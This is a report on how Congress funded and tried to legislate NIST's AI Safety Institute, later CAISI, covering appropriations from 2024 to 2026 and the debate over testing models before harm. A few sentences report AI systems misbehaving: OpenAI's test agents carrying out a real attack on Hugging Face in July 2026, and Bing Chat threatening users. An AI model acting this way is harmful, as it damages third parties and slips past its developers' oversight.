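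The two committees also chose different legal grounds. The House committee relied on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and on the law that includes the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which had given NIST its AI duties. The Senate committee relied on an executive order. President Trump revoked that order six months later, which made part of the Senate committee's reasoning out of date but did not affect the House committee's reasons for funding NIST's AI work.

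### Where the House put NIST's research money

The House committee recommended $1,003 million for NIST's research account, $28 million more than the administration had requested. The committee's figure included $245.7 million for what it called "Scientific and Technical Research Projects", which it told NIST to oversee as carefully as its work with any other external partners. These appear to be earmarks, which are projects that members choose for outside organizations. The administration doesn't request earmarks, so comparing the two totals is misleading unless one subtracts them.

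| Research account, in millions | Fiscal 2024 enacted | Fiscal 2025 request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,080.0 | $975.0 | $1,003.0 |
| Projects for outside organizations | $222.8 | $0 | $245.7 |
| Everything else | $857.2 | $975.0 | $757.3 |

Excluding the projects, the House committee offered about $218 million less than the request and $100 million less than NIST had received the year before. The committee used the phrase "up to the request" for critical and emerging technologies, quantum science and several kinds of cybersecurity work, but the account was too small for NIST to raise all of them to the requested level without deep cuts elsewhere.

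The committee gave firmer support to some smaller items. It recommended $8 million for drone training for first responders, not much less than the institute's annual ceiling, and "no less than" $3 million for research on communications between wildfire crews. It could also have used "no less than" to protect some money for testing AI models if it had wanted to.

The Senate committee had more money to distribute than the House committee. Its bill totaled $86.248 billion, compared with $81.940 billion in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Computing Research Association (2024) explained that the Senate had increased the allocation for this bill and the House had not. An allocation is the share of total spending that each Appropriations Committee gives to one of its twelve subcommittees, and it limits the total of that subcommittee's bill.

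### The full-year stopgap

In January 2025, supporters of the institute still hoped that negotiators would settle on the Senate's figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) urged Congress to fund NIST's request in full in the final bill, and claimed "widespread agreement among lawmakers" that NIST was uniquely qualified to lead. Lawmakers probably did agree on this, but the House committee had praised NIST's abilities and still offered it less money.

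The House and Senate never agreed on a final bill. In March 2025 Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for the whole year, which kept the fiscal 2024 terms, including the $10 million ceiling for the institute. The committees' July texts therefore lost most of their importance.

The resolution did make one large change at NIST. Congress removed the money for members' projects, which reduced NIST's budget from $1,460 million to about $1,157 million. The administration had asked to end such projects and spend the savings on new work, including AI, but Congress did not let NIST keep the savings.

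Members could have voted for the resolution whether they wanted to give the institute $50 million or close it, so the fiscal 2025 figure doesn't show what Congress thought of NIST's request.

In May 2025 the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for funding again, this time for fiscal 2026. Its letter to House appropriators, Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), requested $47.7 million, the same amount the coalition requested from the Senate. The coalition argued that cuts to NIST's budget posed "major operational challenges" to the agency's work on AI. It described the $10 million ceiling as "existing law", but its footnote cites the explanatory statement, which has less legal force than a statute.

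### A floor for AI and a ceiling for the institute in fiscal 2026

By the time Congress returned to a regular appropriations bill, Commerce had renamed the institute CAISI and the order behind it was no longer in force. The Senate committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill on 17 July 2025 by 19 votes to 10, a much narrower margin than the year before. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill to support NIST cyber, AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the bill included $1.6 billion for NIST, $447 million more than in fiscal 2025. The narrower vote is weak evidence of senators' views on the institute, since the same bill funds the FBI, federal prisons and NASA.

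President Trump signed the final law on 23 January 2026. In it, Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

One of these limits is a minimum and the other is a maximum. If NIST spends exactly $55 million on AI, it can give CAISI $10 million and spend the other $45 million on AI research, standards and testing elsewhere in the agency, or give CAISI $2 million and spend $53 million elsewhere. Giving CAISI $20 million would go against Congress's instructions, however much NIST spent on AI altogether.

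The floor was $20 million more than the $35 million NIST had counted as its existing AI budget in the fiscal 2025 request, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same activities. Appropriators were evidently willing to make NIST spend more on measuring AI, but less willing to let the extra money go to the institute.

A tight NIST budget is a weak explanation for this. The law gave the agency $1,847.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That was about 60 percent more than in fiscal 2025, while total funding for the departments and agencies in the bill rose 0.2 percent. Part of NIST's increase was probably the return of projects requested by members of Congress, so its own budget may have grown much less. Even so, NIST had $10 million to spare, and the institute's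 ceiling fell to just over half a percent of the agency's budget.

The $10 million ceiling allowed a new office to start work in 2024 before it had any appropriation of its own, but in 2026 it kept the office, then in its third year, at the same size. Inflation had also slightly reduced the value of the $10 million.

### The fiscal 2027 request

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, a cut of 54 percent. The research account, which pays for the institute, would fall from $1,249.2 million to $729.2 million. The administration requested no money for NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps smaller manufacturers.

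The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's other office with AI duties, did much better in this request, which would raise its funding from $235 million to $450 million. The bureau controls exports of advanced technology and had proposed the reporting rule for AI developers. The administration was willing to pay for some kinds of technology security, but it preferred export controls to NIST's measurement research.

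FedScoop reported that the director of the White House's science office has nevertheless told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. This fits the request only if NIST protects the institute while cutting nearly everything around it. A $10 million ceiling would be about 1.2 percent of NIST's reduced budget, twice its share in fiscal 2026, but the institute relies on scientists and services elsewhere in the agency.

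On 30 April 2026 there were still no House or Senate figures to compare with the request.

### Whether doubts about evidence held the money back

The best proof that doubts about evidence limited the institute's funding would be a statement from an appropriator giving that reason. A committee report that withheld money until NIST produced better evidence would also be good proof. The House committee's fiscal 2025 report is a sensible place to look for either, because the committee wanted lower spending and explained why.

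Their stated reason was that "Congress must act immediately to reverse the unsustainable growth of the Federal Government". They wanted to return many programmes to fiscal 2022 levels or lower, and to end spending they considered wasteful or part of a social agenda. They did not argue that AI's harms are unproven, either in their general explanation of the cuts or in their pages on NIST.

The committee could easily have expressed such doubts by asking NIST for a report or a briefing. On other subjects, it required NIST to brief members on the recycling and reuse of textiles within 90 days, and to report on quantum computing partnerships within 120 days and on chemicals used in making semiconductors within 180 days. Its paragraphs on AI required no report or briefing, and it did not ask how likely an AI-assisted biological attack was or whether red-teaming could predict one.

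The committee also supported work on harms that had not happened. It wanted NIST's screening tools to guard against the use of AI to make a pandemic pathogen, although nobody had done this. Fraudulent calls with AI-cloned voices, however, had already reached the public. The committee "encouraged" work on both pathogen screening and AI-generated audio, but did not specify an amount for either.

An even clearer example is the $236 million in the Senate committee's bill for NASA's Near-Earth Object Surveyor, a mission to find asteroids and comets that could endanger Earth. This was $26 million more than the year before and nearly five times the proposed ceiling for the institute. Any asteroid strike the mission might help prevent is an anticipated harm, so appropriators don't have a rule against paying to prevent such harms.

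The comparison is imperfect because the asteroid risk is much easier to calculate. Astronomers can estimate how often large objects hit the Earth by counting craters and surveying the sky, and they can work out where a particular asteroid is going. Nobody can do anything similar for a future AI model. A member could therefore reasonably support the asteroid mission and doubt the case for the institute. That doubt would be about how well anyone can estimate the harm, not about whether it has already occurred.

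Congress also seems to fund responses to harm more readily when the harm has already been observed. The House committee gave the Drug Enforcement Administration $73.9 million more than the President had requested, and compared deaths from the opioid fentanyl to mass poisonings. That increase was larger than the total NIST wanted for new AI work. The committee also used evidence to refuse money, as when it opposed hiring more immigration judges because the backlog of cases had kept growing after earlier hiring. If an AI system had already killed thousands of Americans, the institute would very likely have had a larger budget. But this is an inference about how Congress sets priorities, and the committee did not give it as a reason for its decision on AI.

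The members of Congress with the best-documented doubts about the evidence are the six who signed the House Science Committee's letter in December 2023. Ten weeks later, three of them asked for an extra $10 million for the institute. They seem to have treated poor evidence as a reason to pay for better research, which makes sense if the institute's job is to find out how dangerous AI models are.

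Appropriators may have started small because nobody knew what the institute would achieve, intending to pay more once it had results. This weaker version of the claim is more plausible, and Schumer's phrase "down payment" fits it. But the supporters themselves had proposed $10 million for the first year, and the Senate committee was ready to raise the ceiling to $47.7 million four months after Congress first set it. The institute had hardly had time to produce results by then, so the senators who supported the increase were not waiting for much evidence.

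### Spending limits and members' projects

The House committee stated plainly that it wanted to limit spending, and this is the best-documented reason for small budgets in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The House's first bill for fiscal 2024 provided about $58.7 billion in total, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, while the final bill came to $68.5 billion. The two totals may count some savings differently, but the House clearly started from a low figure. The Computing Research Association's explanation of the Senate's higher numbers for fiscal 2025 also supports this reason, since the committee with the larger allocation offered the institute more.

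The limits constrained NIST's budget as a whole, but they don't explain why the institute in particular got so little, because it cost so little. NIST's requested AI increase was less than 0.06 percent of the House committee's bill for fiscal 2025. The committee could have paid for it within the limits by taking the money from something else, such as the $245.7 million for members' projects.

Those projects probably explain a good deal. A member who wins $2 million for a university laboratory back home can announce it to voters, but would get much less credit for giving the same amount to a testing office in Maryland. No committee report will give this as a reason, so it remains an inference, but it fits the House committee's figures well. The committee made room for slightly more projects than in fiscal 2024 while cutting the rest of NIST's research by $100 million.

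Earmarks don't explain the final result in fiscal 2025, because Congress removed them that year and the institute still didn't grow. The stopgap is enough to explain it, since Congress did not write a new line for the institute.

### A late start, an unpopular order and no statute

Timing is the simplest explanation for what Congress appropriated in fiscal 2024. The institute was too new to be in the budget request, and its supporters wrote to appropriators three months into the fiscal year. Once Congress provided the money, NIST had about seven months left to spend it, and a new office can't sensibly hire dozens of scientists and spend $50 million in that time. But the administration included the institute in its regular fiscal 2025 request, so lateness cannot explain the later years.

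Opposition to Biden's executive order may explain why the House committee didn't name the institute. Conservatives attacked the order throughout 2024, and a Republican majority had little reason to praise an office that Democrats presented as the order's achievement. The committee supported the tests and cited older laws for them, which would fit members who liked the work more than the order behind it. But the committee didn't give this as a reason.

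There is less evidence that this opposition reduced the money. The House committee openly named the work it wanted to stop at NIST. It listed a climate research center, a greenhouse gas measurement programme and a diversity initiative as programmes it did not support, and it told NIST not to spend anything on finalizing a Biden administration proposal about government rights over patents from publicly funded research. It did not mention AI testing in either case. In the Senate, two Republicans had asked for the institute's first money. The clearest evidence came in fiscal 2026, when Biden's order had been revoked for a year, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and the ceiling was still $10 million. If hostility to the order had been the main reason for the small budget, the figure would probably have changed once the order was gone. Members who disliked the institute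 could have lowered it, or members who had disliked only the order could have raised it.

The institute's lack of a statute fits the fiscal 2026 law better than doubts about evidence do. Congress had funded the institute since 2024 without such a statute. But in fiscal 2026 appropriators set a minimum for NIST's AI research, for which they could cite two laws, and a maximum for the institute, for which they could cite none.

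This could be a coincidence. Negotiators often copy a line from one year's explanatory statement to the next, and "up to $10 million" may have survived mainly because nobody insisted on changing it. An authorization would have given supporters a reason to insist, because it could have named a spending level for the institute. Appropriators who chose a lower figure would then at least have had to notice the difference.

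## Bills to write the institute into law

The institute has no statute of its own, and members of Congress from both parties have been trying to give it one since April 2024. By the end of June 2026, they had introduced four bills and circulated one long draft. Committees had approved three of the bills, but neither chamber had passed any of them.

### What a statute would change

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) would have replaced the institute with a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren.

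| | Without a statute | Under H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commerce Secretary can close the institute | NIST's head must set up the center if Congress provides money |
| Name | The Secretary can change it | Only Congress can change it |
| Duties | Commerce decides | Congress lists purposes and activities |
| Money | Appropriators have no authorized sum to compare with | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
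| Oversight | Mostly through NIST's budget documents | A yearly report on budget, goals and measures of success |
| Duration | As long as Commerce wants it and Congress pays | Six years |

This bill would have required NIST to publish a yearly report for Congress showing how much of its AI budget request was for the institute. The report would have been useful because nobody outside the Commerce Department could work out that figure in 2024.

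But the protection was weaker than it looks. The bill lists testing models among the activities that the center "may include", so a Secretary who disliked such tests could have stopped them. The Secretary would still have had to support research on AI's risks and assess ways of misusing it, but could have done both without testing any company's model. The bill also had a six-year limit, so if Congress had passed it in December 2024, it would have expired in December 2030, almost two years into the presidential term that begins in January 2029.

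Writing the institute into law would not guarantee that an administration used it. Congress required a National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in the 2020 act that gave NIST its AI duties. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that the panel had not met in public since President Trump took office. A Commerce Secretary could also leave a statutory institute idle, though members of Congress could then accuse the secretary of ignoring the law.

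### How the institute outlived the order

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, NIST lost the tasks that Commerce had used to justify the institute. NIST still had the authority to do the work because Section 22A of the NIST Act already gave it duties in AI research and standards. H.R. 9497 cites that section for work on "robustness, resilience, and safety". Two months after the revocation, the full-year stopgap funding law let NIST keep spending up to $10 million on the institute.

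These laws allowed Commerce to keep the institute but didn't require it to. Because no statute dealt specifically with the institute, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, could have sent its staff back to NIST's laboratories. He kept it, and in June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which didn't require a vote in Congress either.

Administration officials described the new name as a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. The office's work seems to have changed less. CAISI still evaluated models, and it published an evaluation comparing the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading American models, including the effects on national security. Obernolte told a House hearing early in 2026 that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

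He thought this was a reason for a statute. He said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and that the work needed a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law.

Obernolte's example is slightly weaker than he made it sound, since the Trump administration kept the old agency and most of its functions instead of creating a new one. But that was Lutnick's choice, and in January 2025 the companies that had agreed to share their models with the institute could not have known what he would decide.

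### The House bill of 2024

H.R. 9497 would give the center four purposes. The center would advance the science of measuring AI's reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety. It would also support NIST's laboratories, work with companies, civil society and other agencies on voluntary standards, and help governments, universities, companies and the public understand the problems.

The center would have had to assess how people could use AI "to create risks for economic or national security", and support research on risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks". The sponsors named very few harms, and didn't mention fraud, discrimination or biological weapons.

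A bipartisan bill used the word "demonstrable" while Biden was still president, before NIST used it to describe the renamed institute's priorities. Together with "several timescales", the word let the sponsors avoid choosing between people worried about today's AI and those worried about much more capable systems.

Obernolte, Lucas and Lofgren had signed the December 2023 letter that criticized AI safety research, and parts of the bill deal with their complaints. The center could work on common definitions of safety and security. Its staff would have to follow federal policies on scientific integrity, and anyone could report violations anonymously. However, the bill has no rule about open competition for research awards, the letter's other main subject.

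The bill is much more specific about the limits on regulation than about the harms. It would give no agency new regulatory power, and NIST could not make a company share data. No federal, state, local or tribal agency could use information that a company gave NIST for this work to regulate that company.

Suppose a developer lends the center an unreleased model and explains how its safeguards work, and testers find that the model can write dangerous malware. A regulator could not use the explanation against the developer. It is less clear whether the regulator could use the test result, because NIST produced it and the developer didn't provide it.

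The argument for this rule is that testing is voluntary, and few companies would submit a model if they expected to be fined as a result. But the rule might also leave the government unable to act on a danger it learned about. Which concern matters more depends on how many companies would stop cooperating without the rule, and the sponsors offered no evidence about that.

### The House markup

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9497 two days after its introduction, at a markup, where a committee amends bills and votes on them. The members approved nine AI bills in about an hour and a half. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript.

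Obernolte argued that the United States should keep leading the world in AI testing standards, and stressed that the center's standards would be voluntary. Lucas, the chairman, wanted AI development around the world to reflect American values. Neither mentioned any harm from AI when speaking about the bill.

Lofgren told the committee that AI was contributing to "tangible safety risks today", had already created hazards on the roads, and posed medium- and long-term risks to the economy and national security. During the discussion of this bill, no member described any other harm as having already happened. The road hazards are real, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates car safety, and Commerce had set up the institute mainly to evaluate the most advanced AI models.

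Her better argument was that the science of AI safety was "in its infancy" and that nobody had the tests to understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could do without it. RAND had tried to measure this added danger in its experiment on biological attacks.

The committee accepted two amendments. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labor organizations to the groups the center would work with. Haley Stevens added privacy and confidentiality to the subjects it would cover, and Lofgren supported the change because some generative AI systems can leak sensitive data.

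Members disagreed more about money. Stevens thought the bill's $10 million was far too little, noting that Britain had put over $100 million into its institute and Canada had just pledged $50 million. She offered another amendment, which apparently would have removed the figure from the bill, since Lucas replied that removing it would mean "handing over a blank check". She withdrew the amendment before a vote.

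Lucas considered $10 million "more than enough" for the time being and noted that it matched what Congress had provided for 2024. But some of his numbers are doubtful. He told the committee that NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work that year, while NIST reported $35 million in existing AI funding in its budget submission. He also described the $10 million as a yearly sum, but the bill as introduced would have authorized it only for fiscal 2025, while giving the center six years of duties.

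That morning the committee also approved $5 million a year for five years for another NIST programme, on biosecurity and the screening of synthetic DNA, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). The $25 million total is two and a half times the sum for the whole AI center. The screening bill was also mostly a precaution, so a reluctance to pay for anticipated harm doesn't explain why the AI center's sum was so small.

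Lofgren also disliked the center's new name. She said the Biden administration was already building an AI Safety Institute and that renaming it could cause confusion at home and abroad. A bipartisan group in the House had thus proposed removing "safety" from the name nine months before Lutnick did, though they kept the word throughout the list of purposes. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

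### The Senate bill and what the committee took out

Senator Maria Cantwell had introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on 18 April with Todd Young and seven other senators. It was much longer than the House bill and also covered prizes, public datasets and alliances on standards. It would have kept the name AI Safety Institute, but it opens with a statement that AI policy should "maximize the potential, development, and use" of the technology.

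The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July. The version it later sent to the full Senate replaced the whole April text.

| Subject | April text | Committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for setting up the institute | One year | 90 days |
| Director | The institute has its own, who reports to NIST's head | No separate director |
| Harmful incidents | The institute helps agencies track harm caused by AI | Omitted |
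| Outside research | The institute may make grants and accept gifts | Omitted |
| Tests of companies' models | Cover accuracy, efficacy and bias, among other things | Cover no particular subjects |
| Biological models | Officials consider whether tests apply to them | The same, with pandemics and biological weapons named as the concern |
| Foreign governments | The US forms a coalition with like-minded countries | The same, with special conditions for China and a ban on entities that certain foreign governments control |

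The mission also became narrower. Under the committee's version, the institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems, and the mission clause doesn't mention harm. Harms appear in a separate section on testbeds, where NIST and the Energy Department would give priority to autonomous cyberattacks, software flaws, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April text also included all of these.

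The committee kept the duties concerned with what AI might do but removed incident tracking, the duty most likely to produce evidence of actual harm. The April text would have had the institute write guidelines for recording cases in which AI caused harm and share incident data with allies. After a few years, Congress might have had a reasonable count of observed harms to compare with the forecasts.

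The committee's version would also have let each company decide which of the material it gave the institute was confidential. Only the company and the institute could have seen that material, which would have been exempt from freedom of information requests. NIST could have published combined results with identifying details removed. These rules would have encouraged companies to take part, but a report that doesn't identify the models is hard to check or to use when choosing a product.

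Like the House bill, S. 4178 would not have created new enforcement powers or required companies to disclose anything. It did not authorize a specific amount for the institute. The only amounts the Congressional Budget Office mentioned were $500,000 to $1.25 million a year for a nonprofit foundation to support NIST's work.

### Supporters and critics outside Congress

Eleven organizations endorsed H.R. 9497, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). They included the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI, as well as Carnegie Mellon University, a technology trade association, and advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy.

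Developers had good reason to like the bill, which would give them federal help with testing and a single set of methods that customers might trust, while requiring very little of them. That doesn't make the bill bad, but a company's support for voluntary tests is weak evidence that such tests are enough.

In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, compared the two bills clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*. The group argued that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what either version of the AI Safety Institute could achieve. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to run its own red-teaming, because companies were unlikely to have the same resources and expertise.

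The group had complaints about both bills:

- H.R. 9497 had better reporting to Congress and would help other agencies reduce AI risks, but its $10 million seemed insufficient.
- S. 4178 had more detailed testing duties and a name that matched those of similar institutes abroad, but it didn't specify who would lead the institute.
- The Senate's conditions on working with China could block technical talks on safety with a country that builds advanced AI.
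- The Senate's confidentiality rule had no exception for telling defense or homeland security officials about a danger, and someone might interpret it as forbidding the institute to name the models it tested.

The House bill would have let NIST hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal process, and the Senate bill up to 30. Either bill would also have let NIST hire other people in the usual way. The group treated these limits as the number of staff each bill allowed and thought even 30 was very few, so its criticism was partly mistaken.

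The opponents are harder to identify, because nobody spoke against H.R. 9497 at the markup and the voice votes did not record how each member voted. Senator Ted Cruz, who had called NIST's standards "woke", was the senior Republican on the committee that approved S. 4178. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025.

Sceptics who feared that voluntary federal tests would eventually become compulsory could also have pointed to S. 3312, which the Senate committee approved on 31 July, the same day as the bill for voluntary testing. S. 3312 would have required organizations with "critical-impact" AI systems to certify that they met Commerce Department testing standards, and some violators would have paid civil penalties.

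### Why neither 2024 bill passed

Cost was not an obvious obstacle to either bill. In December 2024 the Congressional Budget Office found that neither would affect revenues or direct spending, which is spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations. Either bill could still have cost money, because the office didn't estimate how much it would lead Congress to appropriate. For H.R. 9497, the office also had not worked out when NIST would spend the $10 million.

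Time was a more serious problem. Cantwell didn't report S. 4178 to the Senate until 18 December, four and a half months after the committee had approved it. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that day, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, shows no later action. The House bill made even less progress. *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, from the American Institute of Physics, lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors and no action after the committee's vote.

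That Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and bills that haven't passed by the end of a Congress lapse. The two chambers would have had only sixteen days, over Christmas, to agree on a name, a sum of money, an expiry date and a policy on China. Republicans had also won the November elections, so a senator with doubts about a Biden-era institute had a good reason to wait a few weeks. No leader in either chamber seems to have publicly explained why the bills failed, so this is only the most likely explanation.

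Cantwell reported her bill without the written report that usually explains a committee's reasons, so readers cannot tell which harms the senators found convincing or what evidence they relied on.

### The Senate bill of February 2026

Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It had four sponsors, down from nine in 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill.

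The new bill would write CAISI into law under its new name. Most of its other provisions were also in the 2024 committee version, including red-teaming, tools for detecting AI-generated content, testbeds, 20 public datasets, more freedom to hire technical experts, and conditions on China. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats that AI makes possible. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop reports an authorized sum for the center.

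The sponsors gave mostly the same reasons as before. Cantwell cited American leadership, innovation and competitiveness. Young had said in 2024 that AI should reflect "our democratic values", according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Blackburn offer bipartisan bill to spur AI innovation in America*. In 2026 he spoke of "American values", a small change in emphasis at most. The bill's contents stayed largely the same after the change of president, which suggests that its supporters had never depended much on Biden's order.

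### An executive order and a draft law in June 2026

FedScoop reports that on 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models so the government could oversee them. CAISI was the obvious place for this work, since it already had agreements to test some companies' models before release. But the order, like Biden's, could not provide funding or bind a later president.

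Two days later, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The nearly 270-page draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's annual ceiling. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate systems, and monitor AI progress.

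Trahan described threats to national security, safety and workers as "here and growing by the day", a stronger claim than most of the institute's supporters had made in 2024, when they spoke mainly of potential risks. The draft would require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and these reports could be used to check such claims. The Senate committee had removed a weaker, voluntary form of incident tracking two years earlier.

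The draft would also override state laws on the development of frontier models. States could still regulate models after their release and apply general laws to AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, argued that fifty sets of rules would make the United States fall behind China.

Combining CAISI's statute with a provision overriding state AI laws could help or hurt the institute. Some members of Congress might accept a larger federal testing office in order to override state laws, or accept the override in order to get the office. But members who want states to regulate AI would have to vote against CAISI's statute to oppose the override, even if they have no objection to CAISI.

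### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

Three weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte brought a separate, much smaller bill, H.R. 9363, to the House Science Committee. The committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, before OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack can't have influenced the vote.

| Proposal | Authorized for the institute | Total | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
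| H.R. 9497, 2024 | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $10 million | Voice vote |
| S. 4178, 2024 | No sum | – | Voice vote |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 draft | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $300 million | None |
| H.R. 9363, 2026 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $120 million | Unanimous |

Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call. That would have totaled $600 million over the same six years. He withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have removed a limit on hiring technical experts. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, but he expected to have a better idea once the bill was ready for the House floor.

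The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also supported a higher figure, but he wanted to authorize CAISI in a way that would "not undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have worried that a large sum would lose the bill votes later.

In 2024, a Democrat asked for more money and the Republican chairman thought $10 million was plenty. By 2026, a Republican sponsor was asking for ten times as much, and the Republican chairman agreed that the bill's figure was too low. Neither of them argued that more evidence of harm had to come first. They lacked an estimate of what the work would cost, which NIST could produce by listing the tests it wants to run and the staff and computing they require.

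Appropriators could still limit CAISI to $10 million a year, whatever amount Congress authorized. But if the statute authorized $100 million, CAISI's supporters could point to a $90 million gap between its authorization and its funding.

### From safety to security

Between 2024 and 2026, the bills' wording changed most in its use of "safety". The Senate's 2024 bill had the word in the institute's name, and the House's 2024 bill had it in the list of purposes. H.R. 9363 would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The Trump administration has since renamed the office CAISSI, so passing the bill with that name would mean renaming it again.

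Security usually means protection against people who intend harm, such as hackers, terrorists or foreign governments. Safety also covers accidents, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose. An office that works only on security could reasonably ignore the chatbot. The bills don't restrict the institute to security, but a future director with limited money might use the name to decide what to drop.

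A less visible disagreement is over what work the office should do. Obernolte says its evaluations of models are essential for "creating a regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. A hospital regulator, for example, could use CAISI's methods to test a diagnostic tool. Kratsios said at the same hearing that CAISI should focus on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards that would help AI spread through many industries.

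The two jobs overlap, because a good standard for testing AI has to come from people who have tested it, but they need different budgets. Writing standards mostly takes experts and meetings, while evaluating every important new model takes computing power, security clearances and staff who can keep up with several companies at once. Obernolte's $100 million makes sense for an office that does both, and the present $10 million is closer to what an office that only writes standards would need.

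### A possible route through the defense bill

After the committee's vote in June, Obernolte still had to get H.R. 9363 through the full House and then the Senate. Small technical bills often can't get time on the floor, so their sponsors try to attach them to a bill that Congress is sure to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy every year.

NIST's existing AI duties became law through the annual defense act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was one division of the defense act for fiscal 2021, and H.R. 9497 takes its definition of an AI system from the defense act for fiscal 2023. H.R. 9363 would fit fairly well in a defense act, since it had no recorded opponents in committee and its purpose is now mostly security. The Great American AI Act would be much harder to attach, because the 270-page bill includes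 disputed provisions on state laws that the defense committees would have to settle first.

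## Whether testing can be justified before harm occurs

The bills to write the institute into law all assume that the government should test AI models before the worst harms have happened. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm.
2. If the government waits for that harm to prove the danger, it may be too late to prevent it.
3. Tests by a public body would reveal the danger or help to reduce it.
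4. The tests cost little compared with the harm.

Officials didn't usually state the argument in this form, but most of the institute's supporters relied on parts of it. The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if a model could help someone start a pandemic but no test could detect that ability, an institute that tested models would be a waste of money.

### Whether AI could cause severe harm

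The first premise is only that severe harm is possible, so it is hard to refute. Critics object that knowing harm is possible isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI Snake Oil* that it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor among several people who want more evidence before governments act.

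Researchers can still test some of the steps that lead to a disaster. A biological attack, for example, requires planning and then a lot of laboratory work. RAND tested planning and found no clear benefit from 2023 chatbots. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of laboratory work, in which some novices had help from mid-2025 AI models and others had only the internet. The novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, though they did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

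This trial counts against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a biological attacker. It is weaker evidence about people with some training or about later models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because a hacking test on a computer is much closer to a real attack than a biology exam is to laboratory work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also carried out a real attack.

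### How much proof to wait for

Researchers have debated the second premise under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" to address it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

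Casper and his co-authors replied that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it is not neutral. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a technology can work well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

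Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. These cases show that companies can exploit a demand for proof. But the researchers chose them already knowing that tobacco causes cancer. Someone who chose false alarms instead could draw the opposite lesson, so historical examples can't settle how much proof to require for AI.

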